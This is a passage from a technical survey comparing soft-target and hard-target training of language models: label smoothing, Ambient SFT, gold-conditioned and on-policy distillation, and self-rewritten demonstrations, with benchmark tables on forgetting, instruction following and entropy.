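Ambient SFT scored 5 to 6 points lower than SFT on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its response, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Pretrained models are bad at this, so a target that preserves their behaviour also preserves this weakness.

Longer training made SFT better at following instructions but worse at math. On a set of 215,000 examples, going from two passes to six raised its IFEval score from 71.0 to 80.8 and lowered its MATH score from 37.3 to 30.0. Over the same period, Ambient SFT rose from 63.8 to 73.4 on IFEval, and its other scores stayed within about two points. It avoided the forgetting but still finished about 7 points behind SFT on IFEval.

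Daras and colleagues traced the problem to the mixture of data, which came from 21 sources, some much more familiar to the starting model than others. Setting a separate temperature for each source raised the IFEval score to match SFT's at 1.7 billion parameters and slightly exceed it at 4 and 8 billion, but lowered trivia scores by 1 or 2 points. The best IFEval score at 1.7 billion parameters in the main comparison, 65.6, came from NEFTune, a hard-target method that adds random noise to the model's input vectors during training.

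Gold-conditioned distillation has a different problem, because two of its four starting models had already learned to follow instructions. These are the IFEval scores after training on tool use:

| Model | Before | SFT | Gold-conditioned distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.3 | 40.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.1 | 29.2 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.0 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
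| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.8 | 33.1 | 32.2 |

In three of the four models, the soft target did more damage than the hard one. This does not fit the claim that soft targets protect a model from becoming stuck in one format. A likely reason is that the teacher has the complete answer in its prompt, including the tool-use layout, so it can predict every marker with near certainty, which makes its soft targets almost the same as hard ones. The differences are small and come from single runs. After training on news questions, gold-conditioned distillation did better than SFT on IFEval in two of three models.

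### Larger teachers: better reasoning, slower facts

A larger teacher can supply knowledge that the starting model lacks. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of knowledge transfer from the teacher much better than others. The study tested distillation during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to learn from a smaller, carefully chosen collection of text. The student, OLMo-2 1B, had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It then trained on 60 billion more, either with hard targets alone or with an equal mixture of the hard loss and a soft loss from an instruction-tuned 7B teacher.

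The mixture raised the average on six reasoning tests from 26.1 to 36.1, but lowered the average on three tests of recalling facts without answer options from 30.3 to 29.0. The drop in recall was small, but it appeared with teachers of three sizes, both directions of the KL divergence and every weight tried on the soft loss. When the student was instead trained from random parameters on the same collection of text, a moderate weight on the soft loss improved both reasoning and recall.

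He and colleagues attribute the difference to what the student still has to learn. Teachers are confident about the next token in maths but much less so in general text, where facts tend to appear. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those it was least confident about. Mid-training therefore mainly has to teach facts that the teacher is unsure of.

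For those facts the soft loss weakens the lesson in the text. With equal weights on the two losses, the gradient on the correct token's logit is

$$p - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\right)$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for that token and $t$ the teacher's. If these are 0.02 and 0.05, the gradient is about −0.51, compared with −0.98 for a hard target. He and colleagues measured the same reduction, to about half, on the facts with the least confident teacher predictions.

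The two students' scores on facts evened out (27.4 and 27.5) after the same later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because the hard-target student forgot more during that training. The soft-target student was still 7 points ahead in reasoning.

A teacher that is given the fact should not have this weakness, and the news experiment by Zhu and colleagues tests this. They trained three models on 400 questions about events after the models' training data ended, then asked the same questions in different words. Gold-conditioned distillation and SFT had similar accuracy overall: 38.0% against 36.8% with the 3B model, 38.8% against 35.5% with the 4B model, and 45.8% against 48.3% with Llama. But when they kept the hard target and added a penalty for moving away from the starting model's distribution, the 3B model learned far fewer of the facts at every penalty weight of 0.3 or above,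 because the starting model had never been trained on them.

In ordinary distillation, the advantage of soft targets varies a lot between student models. Wang and colleagues' small Llama student did much better with soft targets than with hard ones, while their larger Qwen student did slightly worse. Soft targets led by 1.1 points for a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.1 points for a coding model with 1.3 billion.

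Answer format may partly explain the Llama result. The student trained on hard targets scored 22.5% on MMLU and 24.0% on ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests on which guessing gets about 25%. The starting model scored even lower. These scores suggest that many responses contained no usable answer. Soft targets raised both scores to 33%, and may have taught the student to name an option as well as to pick the right one.

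### Softness or information?

Larger teachers both soften the target and add new information to it. He and colleagues partly separated these effects with Switch Distillation, a method in which the student learns from the teacher only on the fifth of tokens where the teacher is most confident, and from hard targets on the rest. This raised the reasoning score to 44.7 and kept the factual recall score at 29.3.

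They then replaced the teacher's distribution on those tokens with a hard target, the teacher's single most likely token. Reasoning fell to 38.3, and factual recall rose to 30.6. The hard version therefore kept about two-thirds of the reasoning gain over ordinary training, and the other third came from the soft distribution. Part of the remaining gain may come from extra weight on those tokens, because the confident fifth of tokens had as much total weight in the loss as the other four-fifths.

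Wang and colleagues give the opposite advice about where to use soft targets. Their best-known rules put more weight on the soft loss where the teacher is uncertain, on the theory that several continuations are acceptable there, and reversing the rules made their students worse. They trained their students on text that the teacher had written, where uncertainty usually means that several wordings would do. He and colleagues trained theirs on a general corpus, where the teacher may be uncertain because it lacks information that the author had.

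Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, tested target softness more directly. They trained small models from scratch to match a larger teacher's distributions, and perturbed the input to both models during the first part of training. The best version blended two neighbouring tokens at each input position, so the small models learned how the teacher responds to inputs that never occur in normal text.

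For a model with 135 million parameters, ordinary distillation lowered the loss by 0.017 compared with hard targets, and blended inputs lowered it by another 0.025. Adding random noise to the inputs instead lowered it by 0.019. Because noise also makes the teacher less certain, Cai and colleagues tested whether softer targets alone could explain that gain. They left the inputs clean and softened the teacher's predictions by the same amount, using either a higher temperature or label smoothing, which lowered the loss by at most 0.003. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the teacher predicted on the noisy inputs.

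One of the smaller experiments does not fit well with the argument that soft targets help by reducing noise. Averaging the teacher's predictions over four random disturbances gives a steadier target with the same expected value, yet it helped less than a single disturbance (an improvement of 0.008 against 0.012), though the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The method has also had only limited testing. All the experiments concern pretraining, and at half a billion parameters the method raised the average on seven benchmarks by about one point, from 52.5% to 53.5%.

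### Students that do not match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that in image classification the students that copy their teachers most closely are often not the most accurate. They distilled a network into another of the same design, which could in principle have copied it perfectly. The student was more accurate than its teacher on new images, which would have been impossible if it had copied the teacher exactly. When they added artificial images to the training set, the student matched its teacher's predictions more often but became less accurate. If soft targets work by passing on what the teacher knows, closer copying should have made the student more accurate.

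The pattern changed when Stanton and colleagues used a better teacher, distilling a group of three networks into one. Closer agreement with the teacher then went with slightly higher accuracy, although a large gap between student and teacher remained. Making the student larger hardly improved agreement, so its size had little to do with the failure to copy.

Later studies disagree on how general this is. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) repeated the same-design experiment with smaller data sets and found that students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation in language models. Wang and colleagues saw a result like the original one when they added hard targets to the soft loss. Their students matched the teacher less well on the training text but scored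 higher on benchmarks, which they attribute to fewer compounding errors when the student continues from its own text. Students therefore still need to be tested on their intended tasks, even when their distillation loss is low.

### Results by kind of target

The table compares each kind of soft target with hard targets on the same text. All the label-smoothing results except those for new tasks come from the 1.7-billion-parameter model of Daras and colleagues.

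| Soft target | New tasks | Earlier abilities | Following instructions | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Up to 3 points better at tool use, sometimes worse | About the same | 4 points worse | About the same |
| SoFT | Better at customer service, worse at terminal tasks | Better at 7B and 8B | No direct test | No direct test |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | Better at tool use, even in science | Between 0.3 points worse and 1.4 points better | Worse in 3 of 4 models after tool use | Better in 2 of 3 models |
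| Ambient SFT | Better on 5 of 6 tests after reasoning training | Better at every size | Worse up to 8B, equal at 14B | Forgets fewer |
| Distribution of a larger teacher | Usually better reasoning | Depends on the student | Slightly better after later fine-tuning | Learns fewer in mid-training |

None of these targets is best in every column. Soft distillation does well on verbatim recall, which the table leaves out, but so does ordinary SFT on text that the teacher has rewritten.

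### What soft targets cost

SoFT needs little extra compute because its targets depend only on the starting model, so a developer can compute them once and store them. At each position, Jing and colleagues keep the 32 most likely tokens, the demonstrated token and one entry for the combined probability of all others. Their 36,000 answers average about 4,000 tokens, so at 6 bytes an entry the targets would take up roughly 30 gigabytes. Full distributions at 2 bytes an entry would take up more than 40 terabytes. Keeping an entry for the remaining tokens also avoids the harm that Anshumann and colleagues found when they dropped those tokens.

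Ambient SFT needs a second copy of the model in memory but runs it on only a quarter of the updates, so training takes about 1.1 times as long. Gold-conditioned distillation runs its teacher on every update, with a longer prompt, and cannot reuse stored teacher outputs because the teacher keeps changing. Accuracy also depends on how fast the teacher changes. When the teacher moved 20% of the way to the student after each update, accuracy on tool use fell to 16%, and when it copied the student completely, accuracy fell to zero.

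A larger teacher requires far more computation. By the usual estimate, the backward pass in training takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a 7B teacher that processes every token more than triples the computation needed to train a 1B student. An even larger teacher may not help, because of the capacity gap. When He and colleagues used Switch Distillation, the student scored 42.1 in reasoning with a 13B teacher and 44.7 with a 7B teacher.

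These methods also have settings that SFT lacks, such as a budget for each subject or a temperature for each source of data, and a developer has to train several models to choose them. Most of the comparisons give the hard-target and soft-target students the same number of tokens but ignore the difference in computation. With the computation needed for one pass with a 7B teacher, the 1B student could have made three passes with hard targets. Ren and colleagues found that extra passes helped a lot on long chains of thought.

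## The effect of who wrote the training text

Many methods that developers call soft distillation replace the hard target with a teacher's probabilities and also replace the demonstrations with text that the student writes itself. If such a method beats SFT, either change could be the reason. The comparisons in the previous section avoided this problem by keeping the training text the same, as gold-conditioned distillation does by using the demonstrated answers.

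| | Hard target | Soft target |
|---|---|---|
| Text by people or another model | SFT on demonstrations, hard distillation, DFT | Soft distillation, SoFT, Ambient SFT, gold-conditioned distillation |
| Text by the student | SFT on the student's own answers, self-rewritten demonstrations | On-policy distillation (GKD, MiniLLM), SDFT |

Reinforcement learning fits best in the bottom left cell because it raises or lowers the probability of the exact tokens the student wrote, depending on the reward. The student can write its text once, before training, or keep writing new text as training changes it, and only text written the second way is on-policy.

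### Continuing from a mistake

Suppose a demonstration contains "15 × 12 = 180", but the student writes "15 × 12 = 170" when generating its own solution. No training example continues from 170, so the student has not been trained to detect the error, whether its targets were hard or soft.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, connect this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a learner that has seen only an expert's actions does badly in situations the expert's examples don't cover. The usual remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and train the learner on the answers. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much this problem matters for text.

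### On-policy distillation step by step

Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), applies the same remedy to language models. In its on-policy form, it repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's at each position, treating the answer as fixed.
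4. The updated student writes new answers.

GKD works with several measures of the gap between the two distributions. Later methods often use the reverse KL. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $t$ for the teacher's, the reverse KL and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{t_v}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)}{\partial z_v}=p_v\left(\log\frac{p_v}{t_v}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)\right)$$

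In the earlier example about inches, the teacher gave "a", "each", "one" and "the" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gave each 0.25. The gradient of the forward KL is (−0.35, −0.05, 0.17, 0.23), and that of the reverse KL is (−0.38, −0.21, 0.12, 0.47). The reverse KL's strongest effect is to lower the probability of "the", which the student might well write but the teacher almost never would.

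The reverse KL gives the student very little training signal about tokens it would almost never write. If the student's probabilities are 0.900, 0.001, 0.079 and 0.020, with 0.001 on "each", the gradient on "each" is −0.30 under the forward KL but only −0.006 under the reverse KL.

Thinking Machines uses a version that takes less compute because it needs the teacher's probability only for the token the student wrote. The reward for that token is $\log t - \log p$, so "a" gets 0.88 in the first example and "the" gets −2.53. Averaged over many samples, this gives the same gradient as the full formula. In one case, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from the text before it.

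### Early results

Agarwal and colleagues used a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters as the teacher and smaller T5 models, with 77 to 800 million parameters, as students that had already been through SFT. Training with soft targets on student-written summaries, using only 5% of the news articles and no human summaries, worked better than training with soft targets on the full set of human summaries. Both used soft targets, so this is good evidence that the text itself matters. On grade-school maths, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share passed a quarter. The best measure of the gap between teacher and student varied by task, and forward KL did well on maths.

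In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied the reverse KL to whole answers, so that the training signal for each token also depends on the tokens that follow it. This objective favoured very short answers, and small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. The researchers corrected for length and mixed the teacher's distribution into the sampling with a weight of 20%, so the text did not come from the student alone.

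All four kinds of training were compared on 500 held-out instructions. The scores are GPT-4's ratings of the student's responses as a percentage of its ratings of the reference answers.

| Student | Hard target, human text | Soft target, human text | Hard target, teacher's text | MiniLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | 55.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
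| LLaMA 7B | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

Softening the target made no difference for the smallest student, while training it with MiniLLM raised its score by 8 points. But MiniLLM changed both the training text and the direction of the KL divergence, so the gain may not come from the text alone. The tests also sampled responses at a temperature of 1, which Agarwal and colleagues found favours measures close to the reverse KL. They found that the choice of measure made little difference when the model always picked the most likely token.

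### Accuracy and cost

Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts first brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 updates, using about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation took about a ninth of the computation if the SFT data already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate it. These savings assume that SFT would have kept improving at the same rate, which was not tested.

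The post also cites results from Qwen's developers, who started from a model that scored 55.0%. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The student writes the training text in both methods, so distillation needs fewer GPU hours because the teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas RL gives one reward per answer.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single maths problem for 20 updates, with 256 new answers each time. The student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. RL on a single repeated problem often makes a model memorise the final answer, but here the student had 5,120 different solutions to learn from, with feedback on every step.

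On-policy distillation can also restore behaviour that SFT has damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, with or without chat replies that the model had written before this training. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for distillation on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
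| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Although the distillation used no company documents, the model kept its new knowledge and answered more questions about the documents than before. Training on the documents had apparently made some of that knowledge harder to use.

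### Another model's style

SFT on another model's text can lower scores on unrelated tasks. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' replies to general chat prompts. The tuned models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some got much worse at maths, especially at problems that need long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the replies came from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Removing the few maths problems from the chat data made no difference.

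The students still had most of their ability. A little further training on chat replies a student had written before tuning usually restored most of its maths score, although those replies taught it no maths. Starting a tuned Qwen model's answer with a passage from the original Qwen model also helped. In another test, half the training examples paired one label with the student's own text, and the other half paired a second label with another model's text. The student did worse at maths only when the prompt contained the second label.

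The researchers concluded that the students had adopted a style of reasoning they were bad at using. But an unusual style did little harm when students had written the training text themselves. In one experiment, models answered the chat prompts in a pirate voice, and each then trained on its own answers without the pirate instruction. Their IFEval scores fell, but they otherwise lost little or nothing. A likely reason is that the pirate voice changed the vocabulary but not the models' usual way of working through a problem.

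Some of the damage may extend beyond style. After full fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly. Allowing a tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close its gap to the original model. Most of these students were much larger than models usually called small.

The effect of style may explain why ten examples from some stronger teachers made a maths model worse in the output-format experiment. It may also explain why Hou and colleagues' best mixtures contained mostly text from a version of the student itself.

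### Rewriting the demonstrations

A developer can change who writes the training text and still use hard targets. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat each instruction with its demonstrated answer and asked the model to respond in its own words. For maths, they kept a rewritten answer only if it reached the same result as the original, and otherwise used the original. They then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new data.

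| Llama-2-7B-chat | Calling functions | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| SFT on function calls | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| SFT on rewritten function calls | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| SFT on code | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| SFT on rewritten code | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

When the model was trained on function calls, rewriting the training text prevented nearly all the loss in maths, and the model learned the new task slightly better. The difference in coding was only about nine problems out of 164. Rewriting helped much less when the model was trained on code.

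The change in general usefulness was larger. After SFT on GSM8K, a judge preferred the model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model in 23.4% of cases, down from 66.0% before tuning. After tuning on rewritten solutions to the same maths problems, the figure was 66.7%. Both versions used hard targets, so hard targets alone cannot have caused the drop.

### Old text by the student is not enough

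Training a student on its own text can still cause forgetting if the student wrote that text before training began. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers that each model had written beforehand. These models forgot much more than models trained with RL that made similar gains on the target task. In tests with two Qwen models, most of this forgetting disappeared when each model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch, even though the targets were still hard.

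Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when trained on its own unfiltered answers to chat prompts, at every practical learning rate. Such training should change nothing on average, but each finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution, so each update moves the model a little. As the model changes, the fixed answers gradually become text by a different model.

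A soft target would prevent this first step, because its gradient is zero when the student already matches the teacher. A model trained by on-policy distillation from a fixed copy of itself would therefore not change.

### When every student has soft targets

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gave every student soft targets and varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and teachers from the same family. Averaged over medical, science and arithmetic questions, the best accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did.

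Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Regardless of who wrote the training text, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a rate of 0.00001 and fell by 11 to 14 points at 0.00005. With the forward KL, accuracy on the target tasks was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

Chen and colleagues used a default learning rate of 0.0001. Lowering it to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but their hard-target models then learned less of the task, even with more epochs. Soft targets may therefore have helped Piskorz's student models learn at a rate low enough to avoid forgetting. The two studies used different tasks and starting models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

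Training student models on their own text improved transfer. After training on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, these models scored 10 to 15% higher on puzzles with four, with either direction of the KL divergence. The advantage did not reliably persist after later RL.

Who wrote the training text also affected how much of the teacher's format the student copied. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained on their own text with the reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while students trained with any other combination of text and loss answered almost entirely in Spanish. This is probably because the teacher still assigns high probability to English after an English beginning, and the reverse KL lets the student match those continuations without learning the Spanish ones. Neither soft targets nor student-written text alone stopped students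 from copying the teacher's format.

A small experiment in nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* suggests that a student can avoid some of its teacher's failures. The teacher, an SFT model, had learned to fix bugs with minimal edits but rewrote far too much code on new kinds of bug. A student trained from it by on-policy distillation made much smaller edits on the same bugs (0.059 against 0.450 on a measure of unnecessary change). The student also scored slightly higher on general coding (29.7% against 28.6%).

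### Does SFT narrow a model?

SFT usually lowers the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, and people often say that it narrows the model's range of answers. But in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) proved that training a student with the forward KL leaves its average entropy above the teacher's. SFT is a special case in which the "teacher" is the distribution that the training text comes from.

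The proof relies on what must be true when training has converged. If multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above or below 1 could still lower the loss, training would not be finished. With $q$ as the target, $\sum_v p_v z_v$ must therefore equal $\sum_v q_v z_v$ on average over the training positions. Since $\log p_v$ is $z_v$ minus a term that is the same for every token, it follows that

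$$H(p) = -\sum_v q_v\log p_v = H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $H$ is entropy and both sides are averages over those positions. The KL is never negative, so a student that cannot match its target ends up with more spread-out predictions than the target has. The middle expression is the training loss, so a converged model with a loss of 0.5 per token also has an average entropy of 0.5. OLMo 2 models of several sizes matched this closely on the text they had last trained on, both before and after SFT.

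SFT still lowered the models' entropy because fine-tuning answers are much more predictable than pretraining text. The narrowing therefore comes from the data, and the loss itself leaves the model slightly less narrow than the data. This fits the earlier argument about single continuations, since repeated epochs can push the loss, and with it the student's entropy, towards zero. The loss and entropy match only on the training text, so the model can still be far too certain about a new problem.

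On-policy distillation often makes a model's outputs less varied than distillation with the forward KL does. Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student with both directions of the KL and with text by either model. The forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which model wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the direction of the KL had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from the reverse KL, which developers could replace while still using student-written text. Piskorz and colleagues found a practical drawback of the reverse KL when they gave students ten attempts at each puzzle. Students trained with the forward KL gained more from the extra attempts, even where both groups did equally well with a single attempt.

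### When the student knows nothing about the subject

A student model's own text is a poor source of facts the model has never seen. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in 2026. It uses a copy of the model as the teacher and puts the demonstrated answer in the teacher's prompt, as gold-conditioned distillation does. But the SDFT student writes its own answer without seeing the demonstration, and the teacher supplies probabilities for that answer.

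Zhu and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT on the questions about recent news, which the starting models almost never answered correctly.

| Model | Before | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5% | 36.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3% | 48.3% | 5.8% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's early answers, which are mostly wrong. If an answer begins with the wrong event, for instance, the teacher has to predict how that answer continues, and its probabilities may carry little information about the correct answer. The reverse KL cannot be the cause, because they ran SDFT with the forward KL.

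SDFT also did worse than SFT at tool use for three of four models, although all four could already do some of the task. SDFT lowered Llama's score from 52.6% to 35.1%, while SFT raised it to 66.0%. SDFT did protect earlier abilities well, as Llama's average on five general benchmarks was unchanged after SDFT but fell 2 points after SFT. This may be because Llama learned less from SDFT.

To avoid this problem, Thinking Machines first runs SFT on outside text, so that the student has at least some chance of writing the new material, and then uses on-policy distillation. In its company-document experiment, SFT taught the student the facts, and training on the student's own text then helped restore the behaviour that SFT had damaged.
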